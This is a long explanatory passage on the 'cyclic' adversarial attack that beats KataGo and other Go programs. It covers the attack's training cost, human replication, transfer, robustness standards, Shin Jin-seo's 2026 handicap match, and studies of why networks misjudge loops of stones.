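| 10 million | Off | 72% of 50 |

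The attack worked about equally well with and without the defence, so it did not rely on the seki weakness. At 4,096 visits, where KataGo is far stronger than any human, the adversary won 97.3% of games. KataGo's exploitability at that setting is therefore at least about 0.95, provided the adversary played each colour equally often.

More search made KataGo harder to beat but did not protect it. The last two rows cover only 50 games each, so the drop between them could be chance (the 95% confidence intervals are about 69% to 91% and about 58% to 84%). At 10 million visits, KataGo needs more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. To finish these games in a reasonable time, Wang and colleagues ran 1,024 parts of the search in parallel, which makes the program somewhat weaker than if it made the same number of visits in sequence.

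The results are rarely close. In the ten sample games at 4,096 visits on the web page *Cyclic attack*, the adversary won eight by 47.5 to 133.5 points and lost two by 155.5 and 231.5. It gives up most of the board to make one capture, so it has almost nothing if the capture fails.

### What the attack cost

Training the cyclic-adversary took 2,223 V100 GPU-days, about a hundred times as many as the pass-adversary. In 2023, Wang and colleagues estimated that this was 14% of the compute used to train the victim, and a later re-estimate lowered the figure to 10%.

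The percentage is uncertain mainly because nobody had recorded how much computing KataGo's volunteers contributed. Wang and colleagues started with the 6,730 GPU-days documented for an earlier stage of training and scaled that figure up in proportion to the number of training positions. Later positions probably took more computing to generate, because the networks were larger and used more search, so they treat their total of 15,881 GPU-days as a minimum and 14% as a maximum.

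The adversary played about a million games, less than 2% of KataGo's roughly 57 million. Most of its training compute went to the end of the curriculum, where the victim used thousands of visits on every move.

Earlier versions of the adversary were already effective against the defended network with 4,096 visits:

| V100 GPU-days of training | Share of KataGo's compute (2023 estimate) | Win rate |
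|---|---|---|
| 750 | 4.7% | 64.6% |
| 1,206 | 7.6% | 94% |
| 2,223 | 14.0% | 95.7% |

The last thousand GPU-days added less than two percentage points in this test, though some of that training was against victims with far more search. Someone who only wants to know whether a weakness exists could stop much earlier. Starting from an adversary that already works would also take less compute. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) kept the victim-play method to attack later KataGo networks but usually started from the trained cyclic-adversary.

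### One cyclic game by its key moves

According to the home page of the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary first forms a group that the victim surrounds, then surrounds the stones surrounding it. An expert player on Wang and colleagues' team analysed a game in which KataGo, playing Black with 1,600 visits a move and the pass-alive defence, lost its large ring of stones.

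The adversary plays poor, unusual moves from the start. KataGo's estimate of its own winning chances rises above 90% before move 10, and a strong human in its place would also have a large advantage.

At move 20, the adversary starts a sequence that leaves it with a small group in one quarter of the board. The group is dead by normal standards. Elsewhere, the adversary plays close to the edges and lets KataGo dominate the centre. Wang and colleagues suspect that this leads KataGo to treat its position there as safe enough to ignore some of the moves that follow.

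At move 74, the adversary begins to use the "dead" stones as part of an encirclement. Over more than a hundred moves, it surrounds KataGo's stones in the top left. Meanwhile, KataGo's stones there link up around the small group until they form a closed loop, cut off from the rest of its position.

**Move 189** makes the capture of the loop unavoidable. Play continues for another 109 moves, but KataGo cannot make up the loss.

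No single move in this plan is difficult, and the expert on the team learned to carry it out without a computer's help, but the adversary sometimes misplays it. In each of ten games that it lost, it had built a loop or come within one stone of completing one. In four, it could have captured the loop immediately or on its next turn but played elsewhere. Some of these mistakes occurred because A-MCTS-S++ modelled KataGo as having no search and so wrongly predicted that it would not defend. In the other six games, KataGo broke out of the encirclement. It may have been responding to the threat, but the moves were also consistent with routine play to finish a game it was already winning.

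### How the strategy changed during training

The adversary began attacking loops only later in its training. The same expert examined games sampled at intervals of about a tenth of the training, five against each of four victims. The victims were an early six-block checkpoint, the 20-block checkpoint and the 2022 network, all without search, and the 2022 network with 4,096 visits. All four had the pass-alive defence. The adversary won every one of its victories through a key capture that the victim had misjudged.

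Early in training, the adversary often beat the six-block checkpoint, but the expert could not find a consistent plan in the adversary's play. The checkpoint seemed to misjudge liberties in many kinds of position.

After about 220 million of its eventual 545 million training steps, the adversary was luring the victim into building a huge group with few liberties, and surrounding it with ko fights and single stones in atari. The group sometimes formed a loop, but usually did not. The victim's final mistake was often to fill one of the group's last two liberties to keep its stones connected, after which it lost the whole group. A Leela Zero user had reported a similar error.

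This version beat both later networks when they played without search, but almost never won when they used 4,096 visits. It also did worse than before against the weak six-block checkpoint. Wang and colleagues believe the checkpoint did not understand the trap any better. When the checkpoint was far ahead, it made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group. A stronger network that plays elsewhere for extra points is easier to catch with this trap.

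From about 270 million steps, the adversary mainly attacked loops. It still struggled against victims that used search until nearly 500 million steps, probably because the victim's last chance to escape came only a move or two before the capture, when even a modest search can detect the threat. The attacks that succeeded against 4,096 visits seemed to need at least three moves between the last chance to escape and the capture, and late in training the adversary began to produce such positions regularly.

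The gap between the victim's last chance to escape and the capture kept growing as the adversary faced more search. Wang and colleagues compared two sets of 25 wins, one by a version trained for 498 million steps, playing KataGo with 1,600 visits, and the other by the final version, playing KataGo with 10 million visits. The gap averaged 6.4 moves in the first set and 8.4 in the second, a difference that chance alone would produce about 1.4% of the time. Some of the difference may be a selection effect, since a victim with 10 million visits escapes the shallower traps and those games don't count as wins. Wang and colleagues consider this effect small because the adversary still won most of its games at 10 million visits.

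## Deciding whether a defeat reveals a blind spot

KataGo does not play perfectly, so a generally stronger player could beat it without exploiting any particular weakness. This is possible even if the adversary needed little training. Wang and colleagues point out that a more efficient training method might produce a program stronger than KataGo in a fraction of the training time, and they would hesitate to call that an attack. To establish a blind spot, a tester has to show that the adversary is not simply the better player, and that KataGo misjudges a recognisable kind of position that weaker players handle correctly.

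### A novice beats the adversary

Wang and colleagues look for a non-transitive cycle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats some ordinary player, and that player beats the adversary. This could not happen consistently if general strength alone decided the games.

Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a Go novice, played the adversaries himself. He beat the cyclic-adversary by 65.5 points as White and 36.5 as Black, and the pass-adversary by more than 250 points both times. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, lists the results.

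These results don't fit on any single rating scale. The cyclic-adversary won 97.3% of its games against the 2022 KataGo network with 4,096 visits, which would put it about 620 Elo points above KataGo, but its games against Tony Wang would put it below a novice.

Two games are a small sample, but the team also ran the cyclic-adversary as a public bot on the Go server KGS for a month. In the KGS games, the bot could again carry out the cyclic attack, and novices could again beat it.

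One flaw in the comparison is that the adversary's search predicted Tony Wang's moves as if he were KataGo playing without search. The team expects that the adversary would still have lost with an accurate model of him, because it transfers poorly even between KataGo checkpoints. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

A cycle shows that the adversary is not a stronger Go player, but the tester still has to look at the games to learn why it wins. A software fault that made the victim resign at move 200, for example, would produce the same cycle.

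### How the victim's estimate changes

The victim's own estimate of its chances can help show whether a defeat reveals a blind spot. People who lose to Go programs usually fall behind a little at a time. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher whom Lantz interviewed in *go lives* in August 2026, describes a slow grind in which many of the human's mistakes lose a fraction of a point each.

In its losses to the cyclic-adversary, KataGo typically puts its chances of winning above 99% for most of the game, according to Wang and colleagues. The estimate then collapses, often only one move before the adversary captures KataGo's ring of stones. On average, in the games the adversary won, KataGo's prediction error stayed well above its level in self-play until 40 to 50 moves from the end. In one game, KataGo's estimate swung back and forth during a ko fight between moves 248 and 272, while the adversary's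 estimate changed much more slowly.

A sudden collapse does not prove that an agent has a blind spot, because an opponent who reads further ahead can also spring a trap that the agent notices too late. Much weaker players would miss such a trap too, but they would see a threat that the agent missed because of a blind spot.

### A human expert repeats the attack

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's game records and then used its strategy without any help from a computer. *Human games* gives these results:

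| Opponent | Conditions | Pelrine's result |
|---|---|---|
| JBXKata005, a KataGo-based bot on KGS | Even game | Won 14 of 15 |
| JBXKata005 | Nine handicap stones for the bot | At least one win |
| KataGo, newer 18-block network | 100,000 visits a move | At least one win |
| Leela Zero | 100,000 visits a move | At least one win |
| Leela Zero | 4,096 visits a move | Won 6 of 9 |

JBXKata005 was the strongest bot available on KGS at the time, and its operator had no connection to the team. In the one game Pelrine lost to it, he still captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. His 14 wins in 15 games give a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 99.8% for his true win rate. The nine games against Leela Zero give a much wider interval, about 30% to 93%.

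The handicap game is the clearest evidence that the wins do not come from general strength. In a handicap game, the weaker player takes Black and places several stones before White's first move. Wang and colleagues say that a human professional with nine extra stones would win virtually every game against any opponent, human or computer. A top bot that loses with that advantage must have made an enormous mistake, because better ordinary play by its opponent could not explain the loss.

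Pelrine's wins also show that the weakness covers a class of positions. Some earlier exploits of Go programs repeated the key moves from one game that a bot had lost. Such an exploit proves an error in one line of play, but it may stop working once the bot varies its reply. Pelrine instead learned a general plan and adapted it to opponents that the adversary had never played.

Other players have since used the cyclic attack to beat KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. This makes it unlikely that the result depended on Pelrine's skill or on the team's software settings.

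### Transfer to other programs

Wang and colleagues also ran the cyclic-adversary against two programs it had never trained on, which they call zero-shot transfer. According to *Transfer*, another page on the project's website, both programs used their final networks, Leela Zero with up to 40,000 visits a move and ELF OpenGo with 80,000 rollouts a move. The adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

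These rates are low enough to support an objection raised in an online discussion of the attack, in which Wu took part. One commenter argued that the adversary's poor results against Leela Zero suggested a problem with one particular program, not with Go programs in general.

Tony Wang replied for the team that even a few wins are far more than the adversary's general strength can explain. On the Elo scale, a player rated *D* points below an opponent has an expected score of

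$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{D/400}}$$

A score of 3.5% corresponds to a gap of about 580 points. Against the world's top-ranked human, then rated 3,828, that score would imply a rating of roughly 3,245, among the top 250 players in the world. ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero are stronger than any human, so the same score against them would imply a higher rating, yet the adversary loses to a novice. A player rated 2,000 points below its opponent (a hypothetical gap) would win about one game in 100,000.

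The way the adversary won matters as much as the number of wins. Tony Wang reported that its wins against both programs came from the cyclic attack. *Transfer* displays two wins over Leela Zero, by 354.5 and 367.5 points, which is essentially the whole board. In the six losses on the same list, the adversary was behind by 21.5 to 52.5 points.

There are also reasons to expect the rate to understate the weakness. The adversary's search predicted the replies of Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo as if they were KataGo, so their replies often differed from the ones it predicted. It had also learned how to lead KataGo into building a ring, and the same moves may not work on a program with a different style. To win, the adversary must reach a suitable ring and then capture it. If it reached one in 7% of games and captured it in 90% of those (both figures are invented), it would win only 6.3% of games,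 even though the victim misjudged nearly every ring it built.

To test the judgement separately, Wu set up positions with cyclic groups by hand and checked the policy and value outputs of Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another independent reimplementation of AlphaZero. All three misjudged the positions as badly as KataGo did. Tony Wang also cited a video in which FineArt and Golaxy, another Chinese program, misjudged such positions. He added that a wrong evaluation of a prepared position does not prove that anyone can reach it in a game. Later human wins against FineArt proved this for that program. The commenter withdrew the objection.

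The objection is still partly right. A 6.1% win rate gives no useful lower bound on Leela Zero's exploitability, because the bound 2*w* − 1 is negative. The transfer games show that Leela Zero shares the weakness, but not that this adversary is a serious threat to it. Pelrine's six wins in nine games are better evidence that the weakness is serious, despite the small sample. He could see how Leela Zero replied and change his plan.

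### Three standards of robustness

Exploitability is too crude a measure of how serious a blind spot is. Tseng and colleagues use three other standards, which they also intend for AI agents outside Go.

An agent has **human robustness** if no opponent can make it commit a game-losing blunder that a human would not commit. The 2022 KataGo network fails this standard because it lets the adversary capture a ring that a player with a few months' experience might have saved. KataGo's half-point endgame errors are a less clear case, because nobody has tested whether people avoid them. Morse mentions that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, sometimes calls a KataGo recommendation an error in his game commentaries. If only the world's best player can see such a mistake, it isn't a blind spot in the sense used here, so the standard depends on which humans the agent is compared with.

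An agent has more **training-compute robustness** if an adversary needs more computation to learn to beat it. The pass-adversary needed 0.13% of KataGo's training compute to beat the 2022 network playing without search. The cyclic-adversary needed up to 14%, but it also beat KataGo with search. Such figures only show the compute used by the most efficient attack found so far, and someone may find one that needs less. They also measure the compute needed to discover an attack. After Wang and colleagues had discovered the cyclic attack, Pelrine could use it with no training compute.

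The third standard, **inference-compute robustness**, is whether the agent can efficiently overcome a weakness by computing more when it chooses a move. In Go, this means more search. KataGo does well against the pass-adversary, whose attack failed once KataGo used 32 visits, but badly against the cyclic-adversary, which still won most of its games when KataGo used 10 million visits. Tseng and colleagues describe inference-compute robustness as the more speculative of their aims.

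An agent can meet one standard and fail another, since a weakness might take an enormous amount of compute to find and still involve a blunder that any beginner would avoid. Tseng and colleagues wanted a Go program that makes no mistakes humans can easily correct and that no adversary trained with little compute can reliably beat.

### Is such a program "superhuman"?

Wang and colleagues call KataGo superhuman because its estimated rating is far above that of the best human. Tseng and colleagues use the same criterion, and put the threshold for superhuman play at only 64 visits a move for a KataGo network from December 2023. Both groups distinguish KataGo's average-case performance, which far exceeds that of people, from its worst-case performance, which does not.

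Some people found this use of "superhuman" too generous. The post that started the discussion with Wu originally described Go as having been "unsolved". The argument for that view is that a human expert, playing under normal conditions and without a computer, beat a top bot 14 times out of 15. If "superhuman" means that no human can beat the program, the bot was not superhuman.

A commenter in the discussion objected to this framing. They argued that people were carrying out a strategy that another program had found using 7–14% of KataGo's training compute, and had not themselves become better than KataGo at Go. The commenter compared this to querying a simulator of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times to find a winning line, then playing that line against him. They doubted that the person would really have beaten Carlsen. Another commenter replied that this is close to normal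 preparation, because anyone about to play Carlsen would study his games with a computer and use whatever it found.

The comparison with Carlsen leaves out that he would probably change his opening after a loss, while a fixed network does not learn from its defeats. This makes the network easier to exploit than a person of equal strength. But people normally use such programs with the network fixed, so testing them that way is a fair test of the product.

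A separate complaint concerned the word "unsolved". A game is solved when someone has worked out its result under perfect play. Nobody had done this for full-size Go, so there was no solution for an attack on KataGo to undo.

Morse has no doubt that KataGo is superhuman, and he thinks the search for adversarial strategies is of little interest. He sees KataGo as a very good Go player that makes mistakes, as Shin does, and says developers can train it on any weakness that people find. He expects that many more such patterns exist, and says the ring became famous because it is easy to understand. He is right that both players make mistakes, but KataGo, unlike Shin, can fail for a hundred moves to notice an encirclement that a novice could follow.

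Both sides mostly agree on the facts, so stating the opponents and conditions is better than arguing over the word "superhuman". With 4,096 visits, the 2022 KataGo network was superhuman against people playing ordinary Go, but not against an expert who knew the cyclic attack.

### Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo in 2026

In July 2026, Shin beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul. The match is a useful contrast because he won without using a known blind spot.

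The terms heavily favoured Shin. He took Black in every game, with two stones on the board before KataGo's first move, and KataGo received a komi of only half a point. Morse puts the advantage at about 18 points. According to a report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin had five hours for each game and then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute during Shin's turns.

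| Game | Date | Result | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 July | Shin resigned | 245 |
| 2 | 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points | 290 or 299 |
| 3 | 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points | 221 |

*이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (이, 2026) gives the result of the first game, and *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) gives the result of the third. For the second game, 羊城晚报 gives 299 moves, while *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) gives 290.

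The hardware is less certain. 강 calls KataGo the highest-specification Go AI but doesn't name the chips. Unconfirmed online comments mention three or four Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics cards and more than 100,000 visits in 20 seconds. Even if the visit count were a hundred times too high, KataGo would still have had about 1,000 visits a move, well above the estimated threshold for superhuman play.

KataGo's settings are also somewhat unclear. It has a handicap mode, which assumes that the opponent searches less than KataGo does and so favours more aggressive moves. Morse says this mode was off. But KataGo's first move in game 1 was so unusual that he initially thought the mode was on, and he still finds the move hard to explain. He thinks KataGo might have won game 2 with the mode on.

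When asked whether the weakness with rings had played any part in Shin's wins, Morse answered "not at all". Shin planned to keep his initial lead by avoiding fights and simplifying the board. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), game 3 had no fierce middle-game fighting, and Shin secured the win early by building a large area from the top of the board towards the centre.

In Game 2, Shin opened with the "Flying Dagger", a long and complicated corner sequence. In the earlier discussion with Wu, Tony Wang had listed it as a former weakness of Go programs that developers had since created countermeasures for. Shin had memorised the correct moves from KataGo's own analysis, and the sequence filled a large part of the board, which left KataGo less room to catch up. He does not seem to have used it to provoke an error. KataGo's training gives it no information about what a human opponent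 has memorised, so in a loose sense Shin took advantage of how the program works. But nothing in Morse's account suggests that KataGo misjudged the corner.

KataGo outplayed Shin in games 2 and 3, but not by enough to overcome the handicap. Shin began about 18.5 points ahead, with an estimated 99% chance of winning. He finished game 3 ahead by 11.5, so KataGo gained about 7 points on him in that game, and it gained about 14 in game 2. In the cyclic games, KataGo had the estimated 99% chance of winning, and it lost because that estimate was wrong.

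Shin's wins were still surprising. Morse says FineArt wins about 90% of its casual games against professionals with the same two-stone handicap. A player with a 10% chance in each game would win at least two out of three only 2.8% of the time. But Shin is much stronger than a typical professional, and he had hours to think, whereas the casual games allow a minute a move. Three games are too few to tell how much each factor contributed.

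PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* overstated the result by describing Shin as the first human to defeat KataGo. Pelrine and others had already beaten it with the cyclic attack. 천 claims only that Shin was the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, and notes the two-stone handicap.

Morse believes that Shin could have tried the ring attack, but that it would have been "lame" because the point was to see him play real Go. He also believes that the attack's most obvious forms no longer work. The match did not test this, because Shin never tried to build a ring.

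## Finding the cause of the cyclic-group error

The rings that KataGo loses have other unusual features. They usually have an enemy group trapped inside and a thin line of enemy stones around them, and sometimes there is a ko fight nearby. The network might be misjudging any of these features, and a developer who wants to fix the weakness needs to know which.

### Breaking the loop and keeping everything else

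One way to find out is a minimal edit. The tester changes one or two stones so that a single feature disappears, then compares the network's evaluations before and after. In this invented example, X is Black and O is White:

```
  Loop intact          Loop broken

. O O O O O O .      . O O O O O O .
O X X X X X X O      O O X X X X X O
O X O . . . X O      O X O . . . X O
O X . . . O X O      O X . . . O X O
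O X X X X X X O      O X X X X X X O
. O O O O O O .      . O O O O O O .
```

The two positions differ only in the colour of one corner stone. Black's stones on the right are still a single group with the same six liberties. The white stones inside are still cut off from the outside, because stones that touch only diagonally are not connected. But the black group is now a chain with two ends instead of a loop.

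Wang and colleagues made edits like this to real and artificial positions. In one artificial position, they swapped the colours of two adjacent stones, which broke the loop without changing the score, the best moves, or any group's liberties or chances of survival. In a position from a game between a team member and KataGo, changing one stone broke the loop and moved the score by at most a point. White could capture the ring with or without the edit, yet many KataGo checkpoints evaluated the two versions very differently.

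Wu did the same with many of the positions the adversary had produced. He was responding to a doubt, raised in a post about the attack, that loops could fully explain the error, since KataGo solves simpler life-and-death problems in which a group has liberties inside it. Wu found that the misjudgement went away when he broke the loop, even if the inner group stayed trapped. It also made no difference whether most of the ring's liberties were on the outside or shared with the inner group. A trapped group and inside liberties are therefore not enough to cause the error.

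It is less clear which shapes the network treats as loops. At move 189 of the game described earlier, KataGo misjudged its ring even though one stone was still missing. The network may treat a ring with an empty gap as complete, so a tester should put an enemy stone in the gap, as in the example above.

Wang and colleagues' adversaries had trained on boards from 7×7 to 19×19. Against the 2022 KataGo network with 8,192 visits, the cyclic-adversary built loops and won only on boards of 12×12 or larger. This could mean that KataGo evaluates small loops correctly, or just that a small board leaves too little room to build a loop and surround it.

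### The loop-counting hypothesis

Wu's explanation starts from the fact that each layer of a convolutional network passes information only between neighbouring points. He compares this to a game of telephone, in which a message takes dozens of steps to cross the board and the network has to learn each step separately.

To judge a large group, such a network could count its liberties by passing totals from stone to stone. For example, if a stone receives a total of three liberties from its eastern neighbour and has one more on its northern side, it passes a total of four to its western neighbour. Other totals pass in the opposite direction. In a group that branches like a tree, every path ends, so the network counts each liberty once. In a large loop, the totals can keep going round, and the network can count the same liberties again.

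In a forum post as lightvector, Wu describes the method as moving along the group in every direction while counting its eyes and liberties. If the total reaches two eyes, or more liberties than the neighbouring groups have, the network evaluates the group as safe.

A toy model makes the size of the error concrete. It is an illustration, and nobody has extracted this calculation from KataGo. Take a ring of *n* stones with *L* liberties, each next to a single stone, and walk *T* steps in each direction from a stone that touches none of them. If *T* is a multiple of *n*, the total is

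$$C_{\text{ring}} = 2L\,\frac{T}{n}$$

On a ring of 20 stones with two liberties, a walk of 60 steps in each direction makes three full laps each way and passes each liberty three times per direction. That makes six passes in each direction and 12 in total. On a chain of 20 stones with two liberties, the walk stops at both ends and the total is 2.

An error of this size can change which side appears to be winning. When the white stones around the ring have five liberties and White is to move, Black would lose a simple race to capture if it had two liberties but win if it had 12. The 60 steps are also possible in the 2022 KataGo network, because information can travel up to two points in each of its 40 blocks.

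Avoiding the error requires keeping a record of the points already counted. A commenter in the discussion with Wu points out that programmers easily make the same mistake. Code that explores a set of connections is shorter without such a record, and it works until it reaches a loop. A neural network would also have to use more of its capacity to keep the record, so training is likely to produce the simpler method first.

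Training then puts little pressure on the network to replace it. Wu estimates that large loops whose safety is in doubt occur in less than 0.1% of natural games. He bases this on professional play, where such a loop appears every few years and usually makes Go news. Small loops, such as the stones around a one-point eye, are extremely common, and a few network layers are enough to recognise them.

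Even when a large loop occurs, the network's faulty count may give the right answer, because it overrates loops and some loops do keep a group alive. A false eye looks like an eye, but the opponent can normally cut off part of the surrounding stones and force the owner to fill the point. In a loop, the stones on both sides of that point may also connect the long way round, which can make the eye real. Go players call a group that lives this way a two-headed dragon.

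Wu was over 70% confident, and only in the general idea that convolution and scarce data cause the error. The literal version is hard to accept, at least for KataGo, because ordinary code already supplies the network with liberty counts, so it should not need to work out the number for a group that is about to be captured. The error probably lies in a broader estimate of how safe the group is. In one of Pelrine's wins on KGS, the ring's capture became unavoidable almost 40 moves before he took it, while the ring still had several liberties. A correct liberty count would not have been enough to judge the position at that point.

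The toy model can also be tested. If it is right, the overestimate should grow with the number of liberties on the ring. It should also depend on the ring's length, because information can make more laps of a shorter ring. Information travels only about 12 points in a six-block network, so it could not complete a lap of a 20-stone ring. If a six-block network overrated such a ring as much as a 40-block network does, repeated counting could not be the reason. None of the edits described above varied these quantities systematically.

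### Comparing the network's internal values

Minimal edits can also help locate the error inside the network. Wang and colleagues recorded the network's activations, the values each layer computes, at 41 convolutional layers and at the final trunk layer. Each layer has 256 channels, like those of Leela Zero's largest network. All comparisons used the network without search.

They began by asking what changes when a network trains on cyclic positions. They took nine checkpoints at roughly equal intervals of training: the 2022 KataGo network, four earlier ones and four later ones. Only the last two had received adversarial training, meaning that KataGo's developers had added positions with loops to the data. For the position from the human game, Wang and colleagues compared each checkpoint with the 2022 network at every layer ℓ:

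$$d_\ell = \frac{\max_i \left|a_{\ell,i} - b_{\ell,i}\right|}{\max_i \left|a_{\ell,i}\right|}$$

Here *a* stands for the activations of the 2022 network and *b* for those of the other checkpoint. The index *i* runs over all the values in the layer.

The checkpoints hardly differed up to about layer 11. After that, the most recent one gradually diverged from the others, with a clear gap around layer 16 and especially at layers 21 and 22. The two adversarially trained checkpoints differed from the 2022 network far more than the others did, although the checkpoints were about evenly spaced. So the change came mainly from the new positions rather than from further training in general.

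At layer 26, two or three channels differed across the entire board. Wang and colleagues then kept the 2022 network fixed and compared positions with and without the loop. The same channels stood out:

| Position | What the edit did | Difference in the layer-26 channels |
|---|---|---|
| From a human's game against KataGo, ring dead | Broke the loop | Strong |
| Built by hand, ring dead | Broke the loop | Strong |
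| Based on one of the adversary's games, ring alive | Left the loop open by one stone | Visible but weaker |
| From the same game, loop already broken | Changed a stone without affecting any loop | None that stood out |

The last row is a control, which shows that the channels do not react to every one-stone change. Wang and colleagues suggest that the third difference is weaker because that ring is safe with or without the loop. Another possible reason is that Black could still complete the loop after the edit, so the network may have treated the loop as nearly closed.

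The study shows that a few channels respond to loops and that training on loops changes these same channels, but it doesn't show that they cause the wrong evaluation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that layer 26 "may not be the root cause", because it comes after the layers where the checkpoints begin to diverge. The error could start earlier and merely be most visible in layer 26. The evidence also comes from only four pairs of positions.

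An intervention like the one in the ladder experiment would give stronger evidence. A tester could copy the layer-26 channels from the broken loop into the intact one. If KataGo's estimate then dropped to the correct level, the channels would be part of the cause. Wang and colleagues proposed the channels as a target for such interventions but did not carry one out.

The depth of the divergence is consistent with the loop-counting hypothesis but does not confirm it. Information needs at least 10 blocks to travel round a 20-stone ring and at least 20 to travel round a 40-stone ring. Any method that recognises large loops by passing information between neighbours would need that many blocks, whether or not it counts correctly.

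### Why search rarely corrects the error

Search should eventually correct a wrong evaluation, because it applies the rules and will reach the ring's capture if it looks far enough ahead. Yet KataGo's estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

The trouble is that the same network evaluates every position on the way. Suppose 1,000 visits follow a move that dooms Black's ring. In 990 of them, the search stops before the capture, and the value network gives Black a 99% chance of winning. The other ten reach the capture, where Black's chance is zero. The average is

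$$\frac{990 \times 0.99 + 10 \times 0}{1000} \approx 0.98$$

Black's estimate has barely changed. Every White move in the tree before the capture also appears to leave White with almost no chance, so there is little to steer the search further down the capturing line than any other. If the ring looks safe, protecting it also looks like a wasted turn.

Search works less well when there is a longer gap between the last chance to save the ring and its capture, because each additional move multiplies the number of continuations. If each turn had three plausible moves, for example, two extra moves would multiply that number by nine. In the 25 sampled wins against search with 10 million visits, the gap was always at least five moves.

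A win rate alone can't show whether search improves KataGo's judgement of rings. A victim with more search is harder for the adversary to predict, and it might also win more often simply because it builds fewer rings. Wang and colleagues therefore tested fixed positions. A Go expert took games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits a move and picked the last position in each where it could still have won. KataGo then searched these positions again with larger budgets. The table shows how many it solved:

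| Visits | Ten positions from games against an earlier version of the adversary | Six positions with a gap of three moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 5 |

KataGo still got one position in the last column wrong, and needed between 1 million and 2.5 million visits to get it right. So search helps, but KataGo needs a lot of it to avoid such shallow traps, and this version of the adversary had trained only against victims with up to 256 visits.

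The positions from the final adversary were much harder. Wang and colleagues took five games in which it had beaten KataGo playing with a million visits, and gave KataGo a billion visits, a thousand times as many, at its last chance to avoid losing each one. KataGo still chose a losing move every time. The sample is small and contains only games that KataGo had lost, so the positions were bound to be difficult.

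Someone analysing a game can get around this by playing the capture out on the board, as ez4u did with Leela Zero's ladders. KataGo's release notes *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026) describe an experimental option that makes this more useful by storing what the program learns deep in a line and using it when the user steps back to an earlier position. The option was off by default in that version, and it needs someone to find the right line first, so it is of little help to KataGo during a game.

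### Testing whether convolution is to blame

The network that makes these errors is convolutional, as are those of Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and other programs with the same weakness. If convolution is the cause, a different kind of network should judge loops correctly. When Wu proposed his hypothesis in early 2023, he said he had "genuinely no idea" whether a transformer would do better, and he knew of nobody who had tried one in Go.

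In a transformer, the design behind large language models, each part of the input can draw on every other part within a single layer, so information about liberties would not have to pass from stone to stone. Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which is a transformer for images, and otherwise trained it in a similar way. The network had 16 layers and trained for 563 V100 GPU-days. It learned only from self-play, so it could not have copied the error from a convolutional program's games.

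The agent is slower to train than a convolutional one, and weaker for the same amount of computation per move. A weak agent might misjudge loops because it plays badly, so the agent's strength matters. Tseng and colleagues used games against KataGo to estimate its rating at 3,877 with 32,768 visits a move. *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website, describes this as comparable to the strongest professionals and just short of superhuman. The agent also ranked among the top players on KGS, where it beat several KataGo bots.

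Professionals played three games against the agent, which used 65,536 visits. It beat Yilun Yang, a 7-dan, by 12 points. It then lost to Ryan Li, a 4-dan, after falling behind early in the "Flying Dagger" corner sequence. Li agreed to avoid that sequence in a rematch, which the agent won by 4 points.

It nevertheless had the same weakness with loops:

- **The original cyclic-adversary**, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of its games against the agent with 512 visits. That is close to its 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. The transformer is well below its full strength at 512 visits, but the adversary loses to novices, so ordinary play can't explain its wins. The ones that *Vision transformer* displays were by 86.5 to 130.5 points.
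- **A retrained version of the adversary** won 78% of its games when the agent used 65,536 visits, about twice the search at which it had been rated level with top professionals.
- **Pelrine** beat the agent by hand at the same setting. He built a loosely surrounded square group to go inside the ring, then surrounded the ring with groups that had plenty of liberties, so that the agent would have to notice the danger early. It resigned at move 244.

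The retrained adversary's games look somewhat different from those against KataGo. It tends to form small groups inside the ring and leave little open space on the board. In one game, it claimed the centre at move 17 and had finished its inner group by move 49. The agent closed its ring around that group at move 248 and captured it at move 255, but the adversary played back into the space and formed a new group. By move 283 the agent could no longer save the ring, and the adversary captured it at move 335.

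The retrained adversary had used 2,632 GPU-days in total, more than four times as many as the transformer it attacked, although the retraining took only about 409 of them. The 78% is therefore good evidence that the weakness exists, but a poor measure of how much effort an attacker needs. Pelrine won without training a network, which suggests that a person who knows the plan needs little effort.

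Tseng and colleagues also found that the transformer misjudged loops on boards as small as 11×11. They conclude that convolution is not the cause of the weakness, though they leave open whether a much deeper transformer would avoid it. The experiment shows that a network can have the weakness without convolution, but it can't rule out that convolution contributes, because the transformer was a different size, was trained for far less time and faced a different adversary.

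The result is also evidence against the most literal form of loop-counting, in which each layer passes totals along by only one stone. A 16-layer network that worked this way could not complete one lap of the toy ring, so the transformer must either combine information over longer distances or use another shortcut that also overrates loops.

### Hybrid networks and KataGo's transformers

A mixed design suggests that the architecture does matter to some degree. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* presents ResTNet, which combines transformer blocks with residual blocks, the convolutional blocks that programs like KataGo use. Its designers chose loops and ladders as two patterns that a standard AlphaZero network handles badly because they extend over long distances. ResTNet played better in general, winning 60.9% of its 19×19 games against a set of four KataGo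 models, compared with 53.6% for the purely residual network.

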